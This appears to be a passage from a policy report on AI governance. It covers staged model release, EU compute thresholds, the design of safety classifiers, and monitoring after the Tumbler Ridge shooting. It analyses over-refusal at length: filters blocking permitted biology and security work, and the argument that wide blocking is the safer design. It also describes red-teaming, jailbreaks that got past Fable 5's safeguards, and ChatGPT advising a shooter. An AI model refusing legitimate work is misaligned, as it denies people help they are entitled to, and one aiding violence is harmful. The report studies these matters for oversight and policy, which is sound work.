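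One reply is that a delay of a few months can be very useful, which Narayanan and Kapoor partly grant. Mozilla fixed its 271 flaws while the public had no access to the model. In that case, restriction supported resilience by giving selected defenders time to fix their software. The same delay helped far less for open-source projects with thousands of unpatched flaws, but releasing the model to everyone in April would not have given them more volunteers to fix those flaws.

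Another reply is that a rule against publishing weights might lengthen the delay, which is short partly because companies keep publishing them. But an American rule would not bind Chinese developers, whose models people everywhere can download. Unless other countries adopted similar rules, Narayanan and Kapoor would probably still be right that the delay is short.

The argument for broad access is weaker for biological weapons. A software company can send a patch to a billion devices in a day, whereas developing and distributing a vaccine takes many months even when everything goes well. Wide access to an AI model would therefore help attackers much sooner than defenders. One can reasonably favour broad access for finding software flaws and still oppose publishing the weights of a model that can guide a novice through growing a pathogen, but the same model may have both abilities.

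### Options between open and closed

Developers already use several compromises, including staged release, in which a company first gives a model or its riskiest abilities to a small group. OpenAI did this in September 2026, when it announced a broad release of its Astra model but at first limited the strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Firefox is the best evidence that the early stage can be productive. The evidence that it keeps abilities away from attackers is much weaker. There was the leak through a contractor, and Schneier and Lie note that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models, though recognising a flaw that someone has already described is easier than discovering it.

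Staged release is harder with model weights because publishing them can't be undone. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes matching the openness of each release to the model's measured risk, but developers have no common standards for making that judgement. A company could at least offer the model through its own servers for some months first, and use what it learns about misuse to decide whether to publish the weights.

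Access for vetted researchers would address another weakness in Glasswing, the shortage of people who know about unusual systems. Schneier and Lie want it extended to specialists in medical devices and industrial controls, and to academics with public funding. Anthropic's October tiers let more security professionals apply, but no published results yet show what these newcomers have found. Vetted access is also less useful for research on bias or hidden goals unless it includes the model's activations, which a service for finding software flaws would not need to provide.

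Delayed publication has the longest record, because security researchers have long reported flaws privately to maintainers and published the details later. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes a way to check that the details haven't changed in the meantime. For each flaw, Anthropic first publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full description. Nobody can work out the description from the hash, but changing a single letter of the description would produce a different hash. Once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can compute the hash again and compare. A match shows that the description is unchanged, but not that the flaw is real or serious.

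Delay can also do harm. Garrity found 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them, so the reports only added to the maintainers' workload. If criminals had found an unpatched flaw before Anthropic reported it, the harm would have been much greater. For the encryption weaknesses, Anthropic and OpenAI published neither a hash nor a date for releasing the details. They could do both without naming an algorithm. For example, they could promise to publish the details once the most important systems have moved to the new standards. Cryptographers could then judge whether the secrecy had been justified.

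## Rules triggered by training compute

Testing models, reporting incidents and publishing safety plans all cost money, so lawmakers have to decide which developers should do these things. For duties aimed at catastrophic risk, several have based this decision on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for frontier models at 10^26 FLOP, as did an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025.

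### Why lawmakers count operations

The most practical reason to use training compute as a trigger is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas a capability test needs a working model and nobody knows the number of users until after release. Heim and Koessler (2024) add in *Training Compute Thresholds* that cloud companies can check the figure without learning a developer's secrets. A high threshold also exempts small developers automatically, because compute is expensive.

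Training compute is also a rough guide to ability. As it rises, language models predict text more accurately, in a regular pattern that researchers call a scaling law. Models that predict text better also tend to do better on other tasks. The research group Epoch AI points to a similar link between training compute and benchmark scores. Expected harm would be a better basis for a rule, but nobody can measure it in advance. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure.

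The European Commission (2025) gives developers a simple approximation for many language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute is estimated as C ≈ 6PD, where C is the compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. The formula holds for models that use every parameter on every token.

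A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens therefore takes

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP,

which is about 119 times below the EU's line. The same model would need 238 trillion tokens to reach it. It even falls short of 10^23 FLOP, the level above which the Commission generally treats a model that can generate language, images or video as general-purpose at all.

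Developers report these figures themselves. The Commission accepts an error of 30%, so a developer that reports 9 × 10^24 could have used 1.17 × 10^25. That error is small in a field where the largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year. A deliberately false report would be more serious, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical check.

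### Harm far below the line

Many systems that harm people now need very little training. The Commission's other formula works for any kind of model: multiply the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. Suppose a firm trains a CV filter on eight Nvidia A100 chips for a week. At a peak of 3 × 10^14 operations per second and 50% use, the total is

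8 × 604,800 × (3 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 7.3 × 10^20 FLOP,

nearly 14,000 times below the EU's line. Many hiring filters are much smaller than this. Face recognition models, which have already led to wrongful arrests, are also tiny by frontier standards.

Michigan's unemployment agency did serious harm with software that required no training compute. From 2013 to 2015 the agency used a system called MiDAS to find mismatches between claims and employers' records, and it often accused people of fraud without any employee looking at the case. The state later reviewed about 40,000 accusations made by the software alone and found about 85% of them wrong. Of roughly 22,600 accusations in which staff had played some part, about 44% were wrong. The agency took wages and tax refunds from people who had done nothing wrong. The EU's AI Act might not even count MiDAS as AI, because MiDAS followed rules that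 people had written, and the Act's definition excludes software that only carries out such rules.

Lowering the compute threshold would not solve this, because a threshold low enough to cover the CV filter would also cover a huge number of harmless models and would still miss MiDAS. These systems were dangerous because of the decisions that employers, police and officials based on them, so a rule has to refer to those decisions. Heim and Koessler agree that most requirements in a full set of AI rules should not depend on compute.

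### Efficiency, distillation and compute spent after training

Compute is an imperfect guide to catastrophic risk as well. The EU has not changed its threshold as AI technology has advanced. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, those runs will use 64 times as much compute as a threshold set at their level three years earlier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. In April 2026, experts and EU governments were urging the Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

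Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If the compute needed halves every year, then three years after a model is trained at the EU's threshold, a developer can match it with 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP. This is a reason to lower the threshold, but the growing number of ordinary models above it is a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler conclude that it is not obvious which way the threshold should move.

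Distillation is another difficulty, because a small model learns from the outputs of a large one and the Commission does not count the compute that went into training the large one. It does count the compute for generating training text that isn't public, including text the developer discards. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters writes half of the 2 trillion tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model above. Generating that text takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The small model's own training brings the total to about 8.8 × 10^23, still 11 times below the threshold, although the small model may have picked up much of the large one's ability. A company that owns both models probably already has duties for the large one, so the gap in the rule is wider when a company distils a competitor's model.

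Developers can also spend compute when people use a model, by letting it reason for longer or by generating many answers and keeping the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may require only 10^24 in a model that samples repeatedly or reasons at length. These figures are illustrative. None of the thresholds Ansari examined takes such compute into account. Earlier estimates cited by Heim and Koessler suggest that improvements after the main training run can help as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

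A specialised model may be worrying at a modest scale even without these techniques. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) concerns a protein model trained with about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold.

Defenders of thresholds accept much of this criticism. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute only as an initial filter to identify models that need closer scrutiny. Capability tests would then help decide which safeguards a model needs. Ansari also considers thresholds useful for a first screening. The EU's rules partly follow this approach. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer whose model crosses the threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission, and can argue that the model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative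 or after a warning from its scientific panel.

This is a good defence if someone checks models below the threshold. Those models get no automatic scrutiny, so the Commission has to learn about a dangerous one some other way, perhaps after it has already caused harm. Including a harmless model is a smaller problem, since its developer only has to do some paperwork and testing.

### The two tiers of the EU's AI Act

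The AI Act has one tier based on scale and another based on use. Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The other tier applies regardless of compute, banning some practices, such as social scoring, and classing other uses as high-risk. The high-risk uses listed on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include sorting CVs, scoring exams, deciding who gets credit and identifying people remotely by their bodies or faces. The CV filter trained on eight chips would be high-risk, and a hiring tool built on a frontier model would involve duties under both tiers.

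On paper, this closes much of the coverage gap. But the Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and they became law in July 2026 with a new timetable:

| Rules | Original start | Start after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices, including social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models, including those above 10^25 FLOP | August 2025 | Unchanged |
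| Commission's power to fine developers of those models | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and biometric identification | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | None | December 2026 |

The EU delayed its main new protection against biased hiring and lending but kept its duties for frontier AI developers on schedule. The delay came in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have applied to employers' CV filters. On 2 August the Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models. It can now evaluate them, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan,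 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes the Commission questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November.

For some job applicants, the delay could last much longer than 16 months. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. A vendor that launches a CV filter in November 2027 could keep selling it to private employers for years without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Developers of general-purpose models released before August 2025 get no such exemption and must comply by August 2027, whether or not they change the models.

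None of this shows that the EU delayed the rules because it cared more about catastrophe than about present harms. The regulation gives late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities as the reasons for the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first harmonised standard appeared only in October 2026. General-purpose models had no standards either, but their developers could follow a code of practice instead. An interim code might have let the hiring rules start on time too, though far more companies would have had to learn to use it.

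The amendments also strengthened some protections against present harm. Besides the new ban on sexual images, they let more companies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, but they don't require any company to look for bias. Older anti-discrimination and data protection laws still apply, so a rejected candidate still has some rights in the meantime.

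Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendments from the opposite side. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU has delayed the requirements without fixing this. Companies may therefore face the same burden in 2027, after applicants have gone 16 months without the protection.

### Electricity and local pollution

Data centres use large amounts of electricity, and some pollute their surroundings. In Memphis, residents objected in 2025 to exhaust from gas turbines that powered an xAI data centre. A limit on compute might reduce both this kind of present harm and catastrophic risk. But the EU's threshold only triggers extra duties, and a developer that crosses it can continue training. The Act requires developers to document their models' energy use, but they only have to show the documents to the authorities, and only on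 request.

Some proposed international agreements go further. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds. All four would prohibit training above a certain amount of compute: 10^24 FLOP in the strictest, 10^25 in another and 10^27 in the other two. The strictest would also require licensing or monitoring from 10^22 FLOP, low enough to include the 7-billion-parameter model.

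A training run of 10^25 FLOP uses about 7.9 gigawatt-hours of electricity, roughly as much as 750 American homes use in a year. A run of 10^27 FLOP uses about 790 gigawatt-hours. These rough estimates assume that the training runs on Nvidia H100 chips at half their peak speed, or about 4.9 × 10^14 operations per second, and that each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment.

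Even so, a cap of 10^27 on each run might save little electricity. A one-gigawatt data centre that runs all year uses about 8,800 gigawatt-hours, enough for eleven runs just below the cap. Its owner could train several smaller models instead of one large one, or let existing models reason for longer. Longer reasoning would also weaken the cap as a safeguard against catastrophe, for the reasons Ansari gives.

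Two of the proposals also limit the speed of computation, to 10^19 or 10^20 operations per second. If applied to a whole site, the higher limit would allow about 100,000 H100 chips, which need roughly 140 megawatts on the same assumptions. Such a limit would reduce pollution around the largest data centres, but companies could build more sites. Only a limit on the total number of chips or total data-centre capacity would be likely to hold down the industry's electricity use. That option would also have the largest downside, because everyone would lose any benefits of the additional computing.

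No country has tried these caps, so the environmental case for them depends on calculations like this one. Local limits on data centres do exist, and they could conceivably slow frontier training a little. But a developer that one town turns away can often build in another town and put the turbines near its residents instead.

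## Filters against dangerous requests and the harmless requests they refuse

A rule based on training compute can identify a powerful model, but it can't stop anyone from asking that model for help with a weapon. To keep models from giving such help, developers train them to decline dangerous requests and add a filter, usually a smaller AI model called a classifier, that checks each conversation for signs of a biological, chemical or cyber attack. Filters also block harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, a problem called over-refusal. It most often affects biologists and security engineers, much of whose work protects other people.

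### How Anthropic's filters work

Anthropic has described its filters in unusual detail. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, begin with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. The rules for chemical weapons, for example, permit explanations of high-school chemistry but not advice on purifying restricted chemicals. The researchers then build the filter in three steps:

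1. A language model without safety training writes many requests and answers on both sides of the line.
2. Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples and add known jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past safeguards.
3. The researchers train two classifiers on the results. One checks the user's request. The other checks the answer while the model is writing it, estimates after each token how likely the whole answer is to be harmful, and stops it if the estimate passes a threshold.

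The harmless examples are essential, because a classifier trained only on dangerous ones might learn to block any mention of a toxin.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype filter and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. After more than 3,000 hours, nobody had obtained all ten answers in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused many more ordinary requests than later versions did. An improved filter stopped over 95% of the attacks in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and used 23.7% more computing power. Because the 3,000 hours were spent attacking the prototype, they are only weak evidence about how well the more practical version resists attack.

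Attackers later found ways to hide a request in harmless-looking material or to make the model disguise its answer. A classifier that checks the answer without the request can miss both. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore used one classifier that checks the two together. This worked better but cost 50% more, so they put a much cheaper check in front of it. This check, a linear probe, multiplies the model's activations by a list of learned weights and adds up the products. It costs almost nothing, because the model computes the activations anyway. If the probe's score is high, a separate classifier examines the conversation, and the system combines the two:

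final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score

Suppose a question about vaccines gets 2 from the probe and −3 from the classifier, and the system blocks anything above 0. The final score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, so the user gets an answer to a question that the probe alone would have blocked.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Ordinary requests refused | Serious weaknesses found |
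|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate checks of request and answer | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for both | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The final system saves a great deal of computation, but its other gains are less certain. Cunningham and colleagues compare its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% of 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The last three systems also had so few serious weaknesses that finding one more could change their ranking. The 0.05% rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the filter recorded its decisions without enforcing them.

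### Why most blocks are mistakes

Even an accurate filter is usually wrong when it blocks something, because dangerous requests are so rare. Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. Its filter catches 95% of the dangerous requests and blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones. It therefore blocks 95 dangerous requests and about 50,000 harmless ones:

share of blocks that are correct = 95 / (95 + 50,000) ≈ 0.2%

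Only about one block in 527 is correct, although the filter handles 99.5% of harmless requests properly. The result depends on both the error rate and the number of dangerous requests, which nobody knows:

| Dangerous requests per day | Harmless requests blocked | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% | 95 | 50,000 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
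| 10,000 | 0.5% | 9,500 | 50,000 | 16% |

A blocked request is therefore poor evidence that a user is dangerous. If a company closed the account of everyone whose request it blocked, it would punish hundreds of innocent people for each attacker in the first case and about five in the last.

An average error rate also doesn't show how unevenly the errors are spread. Suppose all 5,000 wrong blocks in the second row fall on 10,000 biologists who each send 20 requests a day. The filter then blocks 2.5% of their requests, an average of one per biologist every two days, while other users see no wrong blocks.

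### What current models refuse

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it expected the safeguards to trigger in under 5% of sessions on average (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). If a typical session has 20 requests, 5% of sessions corresponds to roughly 0.25% of requests, five times the rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured on an earlier model.

Much of this over-refusal is deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the filter blocks to reduce the chance of missing a dangerous one. Fable 5 had a larger margin than any earlier model. The system usually passes a blocked request to a weaker Claude model, so the user may still get an answer.

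In July Anthropic published the four categories that its cybersecurity filter was meant to distinguish:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, software for secretly tracking a partner, sabotage of water or power supplies | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a system to test it, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block, until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
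| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches | Allow |

Blocking help with ransomware could reduce present harm as well as catastrophic risk, though Anthropic gives no figures on whether attacks fell. This filter doesn't cover fraud and scams unless they involve malware or another cyber element, so the rest go unblocked wherever other classifiers don't catch them.

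Over-refusal also measurably reduces how well a model performs. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the version with stricter safeguards scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, while the other scored 60.9%. The stricter version failed about one in twelve of the tasks that the model could otherwise complete, even though a weaker model took over whenever the filter intervened. Some of that gap may be due to chance.

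Researchers measure over-refusal with harmless prompts that look dangerous. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that on OR-Bench-Hard, a difficult set of these prompts, Anthropic's classifier blocked 17.4% of those sent to Claude Opus 5 and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Nearly three quarters of the refusals came from the classifier, so retraining the model would not have prevented them. These rates are far higher than in ordinary use because the prompts are meant to cause mistakes.

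A model may have a low refusal rate because it answers dangerous requests as well as harmless ones. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a study of 32 models by Cui and colleagues, in which models with higher safety scores also tended to refuse more harmless requests. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical. *RefusalBench* (2026) therefore supplements its main set of 141 research prompts with 15 biology prompts that a model should refuse, which helps show whether a model does well on the main set only because it answers everything.

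*Blind Refusal* also questions the usual definition of a mistaken refusal. Most benchmarks count a refusal as wrong only if the request is plainly safe, which leaves out refusals to help people get around an unjust or absurd rule. Whether a model should help them is partly a moral question that benchmark scores can't settle.

### Complaints from biologists and security defenders

At its launch, Fable 5 blocked almost all questions about biology. Silicon Canals describes tests by The Verge and Business Insider in which the system passed "What are mitochondria" and questions about mRNA vaccines and basic cancer mechanisms to a weaker model. A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, reported that the system blocked practically the first message of new programming sessions.

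Similar complaints continued after Anthropic relaxed the filter. In September, Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds to answer a researcher's question about a method for breaking open human cells in a patient's sample, which makes it easier to find the DNA of whatever is infecting the patient (bede.im, *Asking open models about molecular biology*, 2026). Opus 5 and four leading open-weight models answered the question. A molecular biologist graded the best open-weight answers at 85% and the answer from Opus 5 at 75%. One of the 85% answers cost five cents. This test had only one question and one grader, but it shows that a refusal may do little to keep information from anyone who can use another model. The researcher also found the filters erratic. In one week, Claude refused to explain what a k-mer is (a stretch of DNA of a given length) but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous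 viruses.

Security engineers have a more serious complaint, since a refusal can leave a flaw unrepaired. techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) is an engineer's account of asking Claude to look for easy security improvements in a product he was working on. Claude found a problem that needed a one-line fix, but then the safeguards stopped the work. Anthropic's own table classes such repairs as benign. The Context (2026) reports that Matt Suiche, a security veteran, complained that merely asking Fable to write "secure code" could trigger the filter.

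Harder cases involve legitimate work that resembles an attack. Chris Anley of the security company NCC Group argues that it is almost impossible to confirm a flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026). Even professionals verified by the developer may get a full answer one day and a refusal to the same request the next. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, points out that refusals delay responders during an attack, while attackers can choose models without such restrictions. Some security vendors now combine several models or run open-weight ones themselves, according to TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026). These accounts don't show how common the problem is, because people who are never refused have little reason to write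 about it.

The US government gave Anthropic a strong reason to block too much. In June, Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and write code demonstrating one of them. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users for more than two weeks. Anthropic says that much weaker models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It still added a classifier that blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more routine programming. If this account is right, the classifier hinders programmers while adding very little to public security.

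### Unequal errors by dialect and identity

Toxicity filters, which websites have long used to remove abuse, show how such errors can fall on minority groups. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues trained classifiers on two collections of tweets that people had labelled for offensiveness. One classifier flagged almost half of the inoffensive tweets in African American English. On other tweets, the classifiers were up to twice as likely to flag those in that dialect, or by authors who identified as Black, as they were to flag the rest. The labels were part of the cause, since people rated fewer of the tweets as offensive when the researchers asked them to consider the author's likely dialect or race.

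Filters can also mistake harmless speech about minorities for toxic speech. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied comments by Wikipedia editors. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, so a classifier learned to treat the word as a sign of toxicity. Adding harmless text that contained such words to the training data reduced the bias. Anthropic uses harmless examples in its weapons filters in a similar way.

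Language models have also refused some people more than others. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography of an invented user before ordinary factual and science questions. Claude 3 Opus refused nearly 11% of the questions when the biography described a less educated person whose first language was not English, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) used invented biographies with GPT-3.5, which refused requests for censored or illegal information more often when the user appeared to be young, female or Asian American. The user's favourite American football team also affected how often it refused.

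Both studies tested models that are several generations old, so their figures shouldn't be applied to current ones. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's preference for white names in hiring vanished or reversed in later models, and refusals may have changed as much. But Anthropic's reported overall rates for its newer filters can't rule out a difference between groups of users. If a filter blocked 0.5% of requests from one user in twenty and 0.026% from everyone else, the average would still be 0.05%. Researchers could check this cheaply by sending each current model the same thousand harmless questions with different user biographies, and recording the filter's refusals separately from the model's.

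### Ways to refuse fewer harmless requests

The most direct remedy is to narrow what the filter blocks. In August, Anthropic rewrote its biology rules with expert advice and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related blocks by about 85%, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Patients asking about lab results and students learning biology gained most. Professional researchers gained much less because questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model.

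Cybersecurity blocks per session fell by about 60% with Fable 5.1 in September. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that they fell by about another 60% with Fable 5.2 in November, and that biology blocks fell by 40%. If the two cybersecurity figures are comparable, the rate of cybersecurity blocks is now about a sixth of what it was before Fable 5.1. Part of the first fall came from a policy change that let Fable look for software flaws. Anthropic says the safeguards in Fable 5.2 are as robust as before. To show that the filter has become more accurate, it would also have to publish the share of dangerous test requests that each version catches.

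Models can also be trained to give safe partial answers. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a way of training a model to help as much as it safely can, using a reward that multiplies a score for helpfulness by a score for safety. Suppose a detailed but dangerous answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A flat refusal might score 0.2 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.2. An answer that explains how a disease spreads but omits the laboratory steps might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6, so training favors it. OpenAI reported that GPT-5, trained this way, was both safer and more helpful on ambiguous requests than o3, which was trained to either comply or refuse.

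A partial answer may omit the one detail a toxicologist needs. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) counts a response as a refusal if it seems helpful but withholds the core of what the user asked for. This rule is sensible because a developer could otherwise lower its measured refusal rate by replacing short refusals with long, useless answers.

Second-stage review also prevents many mistakes. In the system Cunningham and colleagues tested, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier. Out of 10 million requests, that would be 550,000, and the system would block only 5,000 of them. The second stage helps partly because it makes different mistakes from the probe. But neither stage can verify whether a user has permission to test a hospital's network. Staff could review some of these cases, and Anthropic and OpenAI offer looser filters to verified professionals.

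### Whether one prevented attack justifies the refusals

Anthropic defends its wide margin by arguing that misuse of Fable 5 in biology could be catastrophic and that harmful work can look like ordinary research. Scientists who make live vaccines, for example, have to grow the pathogen, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. Anthropic also says that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology.

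A rough calculation supports this defence. Suppose each of the 50,000 wrong refusals a day costs the user $2 in lost time. The total is $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million a year. If a biological attack would cause $100 billion of damage, the filter is worth having when it lowers the yearly chance of an attack by more than

$36.5 million / $100 billion = 0.0365%,

or about 1 in 2,700. It isn't absurd to think that a filter could do this. But if an average refusal costs $200, because some of them delay a treatment or leave a company open to attack, the filter has to lower the chance by 3.65%, or about 1 in 27. That is much harder to believe.

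The calculation also compares a filter with no filter, whereas developers usually have to choose between a wide filter and a narrow one. Suppose a narrow filter catches 90 of the 100 dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 5,000 harmless ones, while a wide filter catches 95 and wrongly blocks 50,000. The narrow filter blocks about 56 harmless requests for each dangerous one it catches. Widening it catches five more dangerous requests but blocks 45,000 more harmless ones, or 9,000 for each additional dangerous request caught. The narrow filter could easily be worthwhile even if widening it is not.

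Judging a real filter requires knowing how many dangerous requests it receives, how many it stops at each setting, and what attackers and harmless users do after a block. An attacker who can get the same help from a downloadable model is delayed by only a few minutes. The argument for blocking is therefore weak for the flaws in the Amazon case, which many models could find. It is stronger for biology, where Anthropic's tests suggested that Fable 5 could give an attacker help unavailable elsewhere. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) similarly judges that Fable 5's successor could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon. But even a very high estimate of that danger would not justify blocking harmless questions, such as one about mitochondria.

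## Monitoring conversations: the Tumbler Ridge shooting and user privacy

When a filter blocks an answer, the user can rephrase the question and try again. AI companies therefore also monitor conversations to close dangerous accounts and, in rare cases, warn the police. Monitoring means storing and reading what people write to a chatbot, which may include things they have told nobody else. After a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, ministers and victims' families asked why OpenAI had not reported the killer months earlier.

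### From a banned account to a mass shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Her messages referred to gun violence, and staff discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. NDTV reports that OpenAI's threshold for alerting police was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. The reviewers banned the account but told nobody outside the company, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning".

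Van Rootselaar also used a second account. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. The attack also injured about 25 people, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who returned, but the company discovered the second account only after her name became public. It then gave the police information about both accounts.

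Two days after Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's leaders to Ottawa, OpenAI's head of global policy wrote to the government that the company had made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible (O'Leary, 2026). Reviewers can now refer a user who never mentions a target, a weapon or a date, if other signs suggest that violence may be imminent. Under these criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June.

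O'Leary dates the work on the new criteria to "several months ago", so they may have been in force before the shooting. If so, OpenAI might have caught its mistake by checking old bans against them. It is unknown whether a report to the police would have saved anyone. The police would have had up to eight months to act, but they would have had to recognise the danger in messages that had not convinced OpenAI's own reviewers.

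### Disputes over the chat logs

British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for information about its policies and ChatGPT's exchanges with Van Rootselaar, but the company did not comply, according to La Presse Canadienne's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026). The commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered OpenAI to produce the information. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order. Scassa observes in *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings* that large American companies often dispute the powers of Canadian privacy regulators.

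The investigation is mainly about how ChatGPT uses personal data in its answers, and whether this is appropriate given that the answers might influence someone's behaviour. OpenAI's silence towards the police is not its main subject. The focus on answers matters because a company can monitor a user closely while its chatbot gives that user terrible advice. The magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device that Van Rootselaar had made with a 3D printer, and later advised her on improving it.

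The public may soon be able to judge these exchanges. On 3 December, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, ordered that the chat logs be released on 8 December. The order came in lawsuits that victims, families and the province had brought against OpenAI. The judge allowed only narrow redactions and held back the conversations about weapons and explosives for now (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026).

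Keeping the logs sealed mostly protected OpenAI in this case. The company had argued that privacy law was a reason to seal them, but British Columbia, whose law it cited, wanted them opened, and in more than a month nobody in the province had claimed a privacy interest.

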